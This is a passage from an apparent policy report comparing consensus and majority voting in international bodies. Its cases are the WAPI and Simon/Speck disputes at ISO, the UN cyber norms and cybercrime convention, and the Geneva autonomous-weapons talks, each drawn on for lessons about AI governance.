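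In October 2009 China formally proposed a new project, citing what it called serious security loopholes in Wi-Fi. In its draft reply, the IEEE 802.11 Working Group found that none of China's evidence concerned the mandatory protections in 802.11i. One paper dealt with routers that used WEP or no security. Two others described attacks on a stopgap that engineers had designed in 2003 to last about five years. The IEEE again invited China to bring WAPI into the IEEE's process. The offer was real, but accepting it would have put the Chinese design in the hands of the group that had campaigned against it.

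China addressed some of the earlier objections. By January 2010, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2010), a revised draft offered AES, a public and widely trusted cipher, alongside the Chinese one. By November 2011 the two sides were close to a settlement. Myles (2011), in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11*, recorded that the IEEE group would accept changes that removed the claims against 802.11i, and that nobody was saying WAPI should stop. But China withdrew the project soon afterwards. In January 2013 the IEEE 802.11 Working Group (2013) was preparing to insist on a ballot if anyone tried to revive it.

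China used WAPI anyway. *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused*, a March 2006 blog post, quotes an unnamed official of China's national standards agency as saying, the day before voting closed, that the outcome would not change WAPI's "wide application" in the domestic market. The same month, 22 companies, including Huawei, Lenovo and the country's main telecom operators, formed a union to promote WAPI. By late 2008, China's national body could cite its use at the Beijing Olympics and commitments from all the major operators. The national body also ruled out adopting 802.11i as a Chinese national standard.

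In 2009 Chinese regulators began approving mobile phones with Wi-Fi, provided they also supported WAPI. Foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added WAPI but kept ordinary Wi-Fi in the same phones. WAPI therefore became an extra feature that they needed for the Chinese market and had little reason to offer elsewhere.

The ISO vote therefore helped keep WAPI from spreading abroad but did not determine what companies sold in China. The 2004 bilateral agreement had more effect there because it stopped a mandate weeks before the deadline, although the phone rule later limited that effect. If ISO members rejected a Chinese or American AI standard, the government that proposed it could still require it at home.

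### Two ciphers from the NSA

Simon and Speck are block ciphers, which encrypt data in pieces of a fixed size, often 128 bits, or about 16 letters of text. The cipher mixes a secret key into each block, scrambles the result, and repeats this for many rounds. Anyone with the key can reverse the steps. More rounds make a cipher harder to attack but slower. Lightweight ciphers are for devices with very little circuitry or power, such as sensors and the radio tags that shops and warehouses attach to goods.

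In 2013, the NSA published two ciphers, Simon, designed for hardware, and Speck, designed for software. The US national body proposed them in 2014 for an ISO/IEC standard on lightweight ciphers. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* pointed out that the standard already contained two other ciphers, PRESENT and CLEFIA. NSA officials told Reuters that they wanted companies selling to the US government to use the new ciphers and that ISO approval would make this more likely.

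Reviewers asked for a design rationale explaining which attacks the designers had tried, how far those attacks got, and why each version had its number of rounds. Designers normally publish one with the cipher. The NSA gave ISO what it called a design rationale in April 2017, almost four years after publishing the ciphers, but it mostly repeated the findings of outside researchers.

The dispute was largely about the security margin, the share of a cipher's rounds that lie beyond the reach of any known attack. The designers wrote that it was above 25% for every version. Reviewers tried to reproduce this from the NSA's own figures. For the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, which has 68 rounds, the calculation goes like this:

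- An attacker looks for a statistical pattern that survives the scrambling. The designers wrote that the best single pattern fades out after 37 rounds.
- Many weak patterns can reinforce each other. The designers' estimate was that this might extend an attack by 50%, to 55.5 rounds.
- A standard technique adds about one round at each end, for a total of 57.5.

This leaves 10.5 of 68 rounds, a margin of about 15%. For Speck, the reviewers calculated that no version had more than about 18%.

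The NSA's designers then lowered the 50% in their paper to 25%, explaining that 50% had been a very cautious upper bound and apologising for the confusion. The new figure raised the margin in the example to 29%, in line with the original claim. Reviewers were suspicious because the correction fitted that claim so well. The designers had privately told one of them that an exploitable pattern probably existed at 18 rounds, 50% more than the 12 they had given for the smallest version of Simon.

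Nobody had broken either cipher, and a security margin of 15% remained, but the reviewers could not tell whether the NSA knew of better attacks than the published ones. At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, delegates put this question to the NSA's representatives, who refused to answer.

### Why delegates did not trust the designers

Encryption software needs unpredictable numbers to make its keys. In the 2000s the NSA designed a number generator called Dual_EC, which uses two fixed values. In 2007 mathematicians in private industry showed that whoever chose these values could have secretly known how they were related. An eavesdropper who knew this relationship could see a little of the generator's output and predict the rest.

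According to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, ISO approved Dual_EC in November 2005, before NIST did. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how the agency had guided the proposal through four ISO meetings. Other documents included requests for money to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Reuters found that the US government had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to include Dual_EC in a toolkit for programmers. ISO later withdrew its approval.

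The ISO/IEC process had already produced one standard that probably contained a back door, so seeking consensus and counting national votes does not by itself keep back doors out. Most national bodies have few cryptographers, and many abstain or approve by default when they cannot assess a proposal. By 2014, delegates who could assess proposals no longer gave the NSA the benefit of the doubt.

Several of these delegates came from countries allied with the United States. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate and computer scientist, told Reuters, "I don't trust the designers." A German delegate wrote to dozens of cryptographers that all seven German experts were very concerned. The head of the Japanese delegation said that experts from several countries had expressed reservations in 2014, and Japan still opposed the ciphers after the second ballot in 2017. Chris Mitchell of the British delegation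 supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but he agreed that trust in US government participants was "non-existent". In the United States, a retired head of the NSA's defensive division questioned whether anyone needed the ciphers, and ANSI told Reuters that it had forwarded the proposals without endorsing them.

Dual_EC was a reason for caution, but it did not show that Simon and Speck had a similar flaw. Their designs are simple, with few places to hide a secret like the one in Dual_EC. A more plausible risk was that the NSA knew a mathematical attack that nobody outside the agency had found.

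### Three ballots without consensus

Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, took part in the meetings. Their account is critical of the NSA, but Reuters reported the same narrow margins in the first two ballots.

In their account, the NSA's control of the drafting made agreement harder. Two of the ciphers' designers were also the project's editors, whose job was to resolve other people's comments on the text. When experts objected on security grounds, the editors replied that the decision to start the project had already been made. They did agree to drop the smallest and weakest versions, and by April 2017 they had dropped every version with blocks under 128 bits, which removed much of the reason for having lightweight ciphers.

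The draft went to national bodies three times, and needed at least two-thirds of the votes for or against:

| Ballot | Yes | No | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

Another 26 national bodies, more than half of those that responded, abstained in the first ballot, so eight opposing countries were enough to block a proposal that had almost twice as many supporters.

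The draft passed the two-thirds mark in the August ballot, and the committee could have treated that as consensus. But the objectors repeated their questions in Berlin, the NSA's editors again declined to answer, and the delegates concluded that sustained opposition remained. They sent the draft out for another vote, and it failed. Under the ISO/IEC definition of consensus, the delegates could give weight to the unanswered questions as well as to the number of objectors, which a majority vote would not have allowed.

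The delegates met in Wuhan in April 2018. The editors took part by Skype and asked for a fourth ballot. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel the project, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The parent committee later confirmed the cancellation.

The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* defended the ciphers, citing more than 70 outside analyses and noting that a majority had supported the ciphers in all three ballots. It gave the required share as an effective 75%, not two-thirds, perhaps because later stages limit negative votes to one-quarter. It also quoted the committee's statement that cancellation was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality.

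The NSA attested that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers. This partly answers the question from Berlin, but the agency could still have known of stronger partial attacks, which would have shown how thin the security margin was. Outsiders also could not verify the statement. The ciphers may well be secure. If so, ISO members turned down a useful design because its designers would not, or could not, share what they knew. An AI safety test from a leading AI state could face the same difficulty if its evidence came from models that other countries' experts could not examine.

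The refusal had little effect on the US government's own choices. The NSA certified the largest versions of both ciphers for national security systems and funded prototypes for government use.

### Approval for radio tags

In November 2018, seven months after the meeting in Wuhan, ISO and IEC published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* described the tags as an important application, because they have too little power and circuitry for most encryption, and without encryption someone can impersonate them. SC 31, the JTC 1 committee for barcodes and other automatic identification, had produced the standards, and it is separate from SC 27, the cryptographers' committee.

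This looks like forum shopping, with the usual result that a proposal rejected by cryptographers was accepted by specialists in another field. But supporters of the ciphers more likely pursued both routes at once than turned to a second committee after the NSA lost in the first. The radio-tag project had almost certainly begun before April 2018, because the comment and voting periods in the current Directives add up to about six months, and drafting and resolving comments usually takes much longer.

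The two decisions also differed in scope. SC 27 was considering the ciphers for general use, while the SC 31 standards cover only communication between a tag and its reader. A lightweight cipher is reasonable there, and a hidden weakness would do less damage. Still, the Simon standard offers a choice of block sizes, so it seems to include some below the 128 bits that SC 27 had insisted on.

SC 31 approved the same ciphers even though SC 27, which also belongs to JTC 1, had cancelled its project on them. ISO/IEC says it reviewed the Simon standard for radio tags and confirmed it on 12 April 2024.

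## Cybersecurity at the United Nations under consensus and under majority rule

The committees that turned down WAPI, Simon and Speck were judging products. At the UN, governments have negotiated over what states may do to each other's computers and how their police should cooperate against cybercriminals. Much of this happened in two parallel negotiations with different voting rules. The talks on state conduct needed consensus, as the weapons talks in Geneva do, so one government could block them, while the committee on cybercrime could decide by a two-thirds majority. The subjects differ too much to isolate the effect of the voting rules, but diplomacy rarely offers a closer comparison.

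### Eleven voluntary norms

In 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven norms for states in peacetime. Under these norms, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, in breach of international law. It should not attack the emergency teams that deal with computer incidents, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts online. States should also help a country under attack, protect their own infrastructure, report software flaws responsibly and respect human rights.

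Several of these norms are quite specific, but the experts called them voluntary and non-binding, and created no body to decide who had carried out an attack. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to follow the norms. The same month, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, but Russia denied involvement.

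The norms are voluntary because the two sides could agree on nothing stronger. Russia has long wanted a treaty. The United States and its allies reply that existing international law applies in cyberspace. They also suspect that nobody could verify compliance with a new treaty and that some governments would use it to justify censorship. Both positions are compatible with norms that leave the law unchanged. According to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*, states confirmed in 2021 that the norms add guidance but do not replace or alter binding obligations.

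Experts from 25 governments tried to go further and failed in June 2017. They disagreed over whether a state may answer a cyberattack in self-defence or with countermeasures, and over how the law of armed conflict applies. The American expert wanted the report to address these questions directly. The Cuban expert objected that this would legitimise military action in cyberspace. The group published no report, even on the points its members agreed on. Meyer, who advises the ICT4Peace Foundation, lists consensus reports from 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six such groups since 2004, so two of the six ended without a consensus report.

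In 2018 the General Assembly voted to set up two new groups. Russia had proposed one that was open to every member state, and the United States wanted another small expert group. A majority vote was enough to start the talks, but finishing them required consensus, which both groups reached in 2021.

A second open-ended working group followed, chaired by Burhan Gafoor of Singapore. It agreed on three annual reports and a final one, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026). States adopted the final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, which was an achievement given Russia's war in Ukraine and the very poor relations among the large powers. However, states still had the same eleven voluntary norms as in 2015.

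The main result was a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* describes annual plenaries, two thematic groups and a review conference every five years. States elected a chair at the organisational meeting in March 2026. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* reports that they did not agree on the agenda, which Iran and Russia wanted to change, or on who would lead the thematic groups. In April, Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, warned that reading consensus as unanimity could slow the new forum and dilute its work.

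The first full plenary took place from 20 to 24 July. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information-security association NAMIB. The UN scheduled the first thematic meetings for 7 to 11 December.

### How the cybercrime committee got its voting rule

A treaty on cybercrime, the Budapest Convention, already existed. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, opened it for signature in 2001. Its parties must criminalise offences such as hacking and help each other obtain electronic evidence. It had 82 parties in June 2026, including the United States, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia helped to prepare the convention but refused to sign it because it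 concluded that one article infringed its sovereignty. Russia later drafted a replacement.

In December 2019 the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution to start negotiating a UN treaty on cybercrime. CircleID's *U.N. Approves Resolution to Combat Cybercrime Despite Opposition* (2019) gives the vote as 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions. The European Union and the United States objected, which would have ended the project under a consensus rule. The American delegate said that member states had no consensus on the need for a treaty.

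The next dispute was over how the negotiating committee would make decisions. Russia wanted to run it through the General Assembly so that a majority could decide, according to GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime. In May 2021 Brazil proposed an amendment requiring a two-thirds majority instead. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty* reports that the amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions. The United States and the European Union supported it, while China and Cuba opposed it.

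The United States had not wanted these negotiations, but it backed a two-thirds voting rule, under which other countries could still outvote it, because the likely alternative was a simple majority. Russia's resolution in 2019 had won 57% of the votes for and against, enough for a simple majority but well short of two-thirds. The final wording, in the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2021), allowed the committee to vote on substance only after the chair had announced that "every effort to reach agreement by consensus has been exhausted".

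### Seven votes on 8 August 2024

The negotiators missed their first deadline in February 2024 and returned to New York that summer, when 155 states attended. On 8 August the chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki of Algeria, proposed approving the draft by consensus. After Iran objected to several provisions, she announced that efforts to reach consensus were exhausted, and the committee voted on seven requests from Iran to delete text. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists the vote counts.

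| Text that Iran asked to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing in the treaty permits the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Limit of the offence on child sexual abuse material to acts "without right" | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| An option in how states define that material | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Limit of the offence on sharing intimate images to acts "without right" | 38 | 99 | 13 |
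| An option in how states define those images | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| The article on safeguards for police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| No duty to assist if a request is meant to persecute someone | 25 | 109 | 17 |

Russia supported all seven deletions and the United States opposed them all. China supported three, including the one on persecution, abstained on three, and does not appear in the vote count for the one on police safeguards. The committee then approved the whole convention without a vote, and the General Assembly adopted it, also without a vote, on 24 December 2024.

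Majority rule therefore protected the human rights provisions, the opposite of what Western governments had feared when Russia proposed it. Under strict consensus, Iran could have held up the treaty until the others gave way. The two-thirds threshold did not decide the outcome, since none of the deletions won even a simple majority. But if the committee had needed two-thirds to keep text instead of to delete it, the text with the closest vote would have been removed, because only 65% (94 to 51) supported keeping it.

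Russia didn't get the treaty it had proposed either. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* explains that Russia wanted the treaty to cover offences such as extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a text about crimes like hacking and fraud. The coalition that started the negotiations had 57% of the vote, which was probably too little to pass its preferred text if that required two-thirds.

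### The argument over human rights

The convention is much firmer than the eleven norms. Each party "shall" criminalise a list of acts, including breaking into computers and intercepting private data. It must also empower its police to order people to preserve and hand over data, to search computers and, for serious offences, to intercept messages in real time. Every party must keep a contact point open around the clock for requests from abroad. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) concludes that many governments mainly wanted wide powers to collect electronic evidence and got them.

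Human rights groups object to the treaty's breadth. Police can use its new powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, even one committed without a computer. Governments must also help each other with evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country sets its own sentences, so a government that jails people for five years for insulting the president can ask for help with those cases. Safeguards such as review by a judge depend on domestic law and apply "as appropriate". A government can also order a service provider to keep surveillance secret.

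Supporters answer that no country has to help with such a case, because it may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, if helping would harm its essential interests, or if it has substantial grounds to suspect persecution over someone's political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Meduza points out that the older Budapest Convention also requires powers of real-time interception, and that the new convention does not oblige countries to intercept and store everyone's traffic. At the signing ceremony, UN Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the benefit to poorer countries and promised that none would be "left defenceless against cybercrime", according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*.

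This answer works well for a dissident whose emails are in a country that wants to refuse to hand them over. It is much weaker if that country is friendly to the prosecuting government, because the grounds for refusal are optional. The convention requires parties to respect their existing human rights obligations, but the governments that most worry the critics already ignore theirs.

### Ninety-six signatures and three ratifications

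Seventy-two states signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. GI-TOC expected it to soon receive the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect. On 4 December 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported 96 signatures and three ratifications. The convention is therefore not yet in force, seven years after the vote to begin negotiations.

China, Russia, Britain, France and the European Union signed the convention in Hanoi, and Germany, Canada and India followed in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. None of them has ratified it. The Russian government planned to send it to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026. The United States has not signed. Malwarebytes' *Around 70 countries sign new UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) quotes the State Department as saying in October 2025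 that it "continues to review the treaty".

The slow start does not prove failure, because parliaments often take years to approve treaties and the Budapest Convention took 25 years to reach 82 parties. The American absence is more serious, because many of the largest email, cloud and social media companies are American and hold much of the evidence that foreign police want. Even when the UN convention is in force, it cannot oblige the US government to help obtain that evidence.

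One provision partly gets around this by requiring each party to empower its authorities to order any service provider that offers services in its territory to hand over subscriber information, such as a customer's name and billing details. A company based in California could receive such an order from a country where it only has customers. The equivalent power over other data, including the content of messages, covers only people and companies in the country's territory. A state with no frontier AI developer could similarly impose duties on developers that sell models in its market, although enforcing them would be hard if the developer had no staff or assets there.

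The three countries that ratified also weakened their own commitments. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam all opted out of compulsory dispute settlement. Qatar excluded the three articles on sexual offences, citing Islamic law and national values. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the intruder breaches security measures with a dishonest purpose. Vietnam declared that the provisions will take effect only through its own law and agreements with other countries. Even if a majority insists on firm wording during negotiations, individual countries can weaken their obligations when they ratify.

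### How much of the difference came from the voting rule

Majority voting saved the cybercrime treaty in 2019 and again in August 2024, when a consensus rule would have ended it. Majority voting is less clearly the reason the treaty's text is firmer than the norms on state conduct. Governments generally like giving their police more power, and the drafters could borrow from the Budapest Convention. The norms restrict governments' own spies and armed forces, and a two-thirds majority for binding limits on those would not have made Russia or the United States accept them.

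Consensus did better than majority rule at winning acceptance. The United States, Russia and China all supported the final report of July 2025, but it required very little of them. The cybercrime convention requires more, and the United States, which has the most important companies, has not joined. A rule requiring the leading AI states to restrain their own developers would be more like the norms on state conduct than a treaty for catching criminals, because the governments voting on it would be giving up something they value.

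### AI in the proposed protocol

The convention came with an agreement to negotiate a supplementary protocol on further crimes, and the next meeting is in January 2027. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* China also wants companies that provide advertising, technical support or payments to be possibly liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's broader draft covers extremism, some historical content and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all for other intentional unlawful acts online that cause substantial harm.

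The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants states to show first that neither the convention nor any other international agreement covers the problem. Anjum and Abdalla make a similar point about AI. Fraud, for example, is already a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a model.

The AI proposals deal mainly with people who misuse AI. Neither they nor the existing convention would require a frontier developer to test a model or delay its release. The convention covers hacking tools only if someone designed or adapted them primarily for criminal hacking and supplies them with criminal intent. A general-purpose model that is very good at finding security flaws falls outside that definition.

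The protocol is also a long way off. The conference of the parties cannot consider adopting one until the convention has 60 parties, and adoption would then require consensus if possible and otherwise a two-thirds majority. In January 2026 the negotiating committee failed to agree on the conference's rules of procedure, mainly because governments disagreed about the role of non-governmental organisations. Any protocol would bind only states that had joined both it and the convention, so the United States could stay outside this one too.

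## Autonomous weapons and the power of one state to block

Iran asked for seven deletions from the cybercrime treaty and lost all seven votes. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons instead work by strict consensus, so any one party can block a text. The parties include the United States, China and Russia, which are all developing these weapons.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has switched it on. Navies have used simple ones for decades, such as guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs use AI to recognise vehicles or people. Armed forces want them partly because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link to a pilot, which an enemy can jam. Critics doubt that software can distinguish a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering, and they worry that nobody will be held responsible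 for its mistakes.

### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, covers weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, and each state chooses which to join. There are five protocols so far, one of which is a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people. The convention has 128 parties, including all the main military powers.

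Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) relays the Guardian's claim that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The claim is almost right. The parties last restricted the use of a weapon in May 1996, when they tightened the rules on landmines, though in 2003 they added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

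Informal talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017 and is open to every party despite its name. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the body of law on how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles also hold that states should check whether a new weapon is legal and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire it. The last principle is that the convention is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

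None of the principles prohibits a weapon. Like the eleven norms on cyber conduct, they mostly restate what governments had already accepted, which is why the United States, Russia, China and India could all endorse them.

In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant they had not agreed whether the result would be a treaty. The Netherlands, as chair, collected the elements in a "rolling text" and revised it from 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Automated Decision Research is the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

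The rolling text divided autonomous weapons into two classes. States would not use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, for example because nobody can predict or limit its effects. They could use the others under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which might mean restricting the types of target, the area and the duration. A commander might then be allowed to release a weapon against tanks in an empty desert for an hour, but not against vehicles in a city for a week.

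### Where the governments disagree

Supporters of a treaty, such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico, want rules like these to be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes further and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The United States holds that existing law is enough and that a non-binding guide to good practice would help states apply it. It also argues that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. It has resisted the word "control" because its military policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". A person can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to launch a weapon, even if they cannot steer or stop it afterwards.

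Russia also considers existing law sufficient and opposes even starting negotiations. India has called a binding treaty premature. China says it supports a ban, but it has defined the weapons to be banned very narrowly. Among other things, they would have to be impossible to stop once launched and able to expand their own capabilities beyond what their users expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so this ban would restrict China's armed forces very little.

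### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Support for negotiations grew quickly before the final meetings. By the end of 2025, Automated Decision Research had counted 46 states that considered the rolling text a good enough basis for negotiations. Another 26 said so in March 2026, and four more did at the expert group's last session, which opened on 31 August. Of these 76 states, 70 were parties to the convention. They made up a majority of its 128 parties, but a majority has no formal significance under strict consensus. In August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president also jointly appealed for binding rules, as The Irish Times reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

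The group finished on 5 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the result as a text defining these weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) called the group's report heavily watered down. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty.

The Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. The expert group's mandate was about to end, so the parties had to decide what would follow it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. A proposal with more support would have given them until 2028.

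Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates carried on informally, which allowed them to talk without Russia's consent but not to decide anything. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Løvold followed the proposed mandate as it changed over the week:

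| When | Wording under discussion |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
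| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes a video message to the conference in which Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The phrase is hardly radical, since the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions".

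The parties adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. The expert group is to report in 2028 on an instrument that may or may not be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a "significant achievement", though ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that she also admitted the glass could look half empty. The talks made some progress, because the group's task has grown from drafting elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself. But that took three years, and the parties will have to reach consensus again in 2028, eleven years after the group first met.

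Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which a Brazilian diplomat said that supporters of a treaty softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The expert group's mandate was expiring, so failure to agree would have ended its work. Russia could accept that outcome more easily than Brazil could. Under strict consensus, the side that minds failure less has more bargaining power, however few states are on it.

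How much depended on Russia alone is less clear. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. While Russia was objecting, none of these governments had to use its own veto, so we don't know which of them would have.

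### Large majorities at the General Assembly

Opponents of new rules can't block a resolution at the UN General Assembly, and since 2023 they have lost every vote there on autonomous weapons. Austria introduced the first resolution with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Each draft goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, and then to the full Assembly.

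| | First Committee: yes / no / abstain | General Assembly: yes / no / abstain | Voted no in the Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 / 5 / 8 | 152 / 4 / 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 / 3 / 13 | 166 / 3 / 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 / 5 / 8 | 164 / 6 / 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The committee counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

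The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024, then no in 2025 after a change of president. India voted no in 2023 but did not vote no or abstain in 2025. China abstained in both 2023 and 2025. The 2025 votes come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

These resolutions asked for very little. The first requested a report from the Secretary-General on states' views, and the second set up talks in New York open to all UN members. The third called on the convention's parties to work towards completing their elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", which returned the question to the forum where Russia could block it.

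The Assembly could have started negotiations itself. It launched the cybercrime treaty by 79 votes to 60, a far smaller margin than the 164 to six vote for more discussion of autonomous weapons. Some of those 164 states may not want a treaty, but Automated Decision Research counts 130 states that support a binding one, about two-thirds of the UN's members. They have most likely held back because many of them still want the military powers to take part.

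The Assembly has been firmer about AI in nuclear weapons. In December 2025 it voted 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the nine, which makes China the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the demand. The demand is reasonably specific but only a recommendation, so the four governments can ignore it.

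### Declarations that no state can block

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits' declarations have no legal force, and each government decides for itself whether to endorse them, so no state can veto the text for the others.

About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use at the first summit, in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the about 85 countries attending reportedly endorsed the latest text, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

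The United States probably withdrew more because of its new administration than because of the wording, since it also changed its vote at the General Assembly. Either way, the declarations lost the support of both leading AI states within three years, even though no state could veto them and they imposed no legal obligations. A different decision rule would not have been enough to keep that support.

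### Two treaties made outside the convention

Løvold concludes that states serious about limiting AI weapons now have to pursue rules elsewhere. Governments have done this twice before with other weapons.

In 1996 the convention's parties tightened their rules on landmines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a ban by the end of the following year. They negotiated in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and refused the exceptions the United States wanted. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

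Norway followed the same plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave unexploded ones behind. The process began in February 2007, and 94 states signed a ban in December 2008. Each treaty took less than two years, while the expert group on autonomous weapons has already had nine years.

The convention's parties returned to cluster munitions in 2011 and considered a weaker protocol, backed by the United States, that would have allowed newer types. About 50 states, many of which had signed the ban, refused to accept it. Strict consensus helped the countries that wanted the firmer rule, because they had kept their veto in the convention even after going outside it to agree on the ban.

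The main objection to negotiating a treaty outside the consensus forum is that it changes little if the military powers don't join. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine ban nor the cluster munitions ban. On this view, the treaties mostly bind the countries that need the weapons least.

Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. The recorded number of people killed or injured each year by mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. The United States belongs to neither treaty, but its last manufacturer of cluster munitions, Textron, stopped making them in 2016. The country has also barely used anti-personnel mines since 1991, though the mine treaty doesn't deserve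 all the credit, because the United States had stopped exporting them before the treaty existed.

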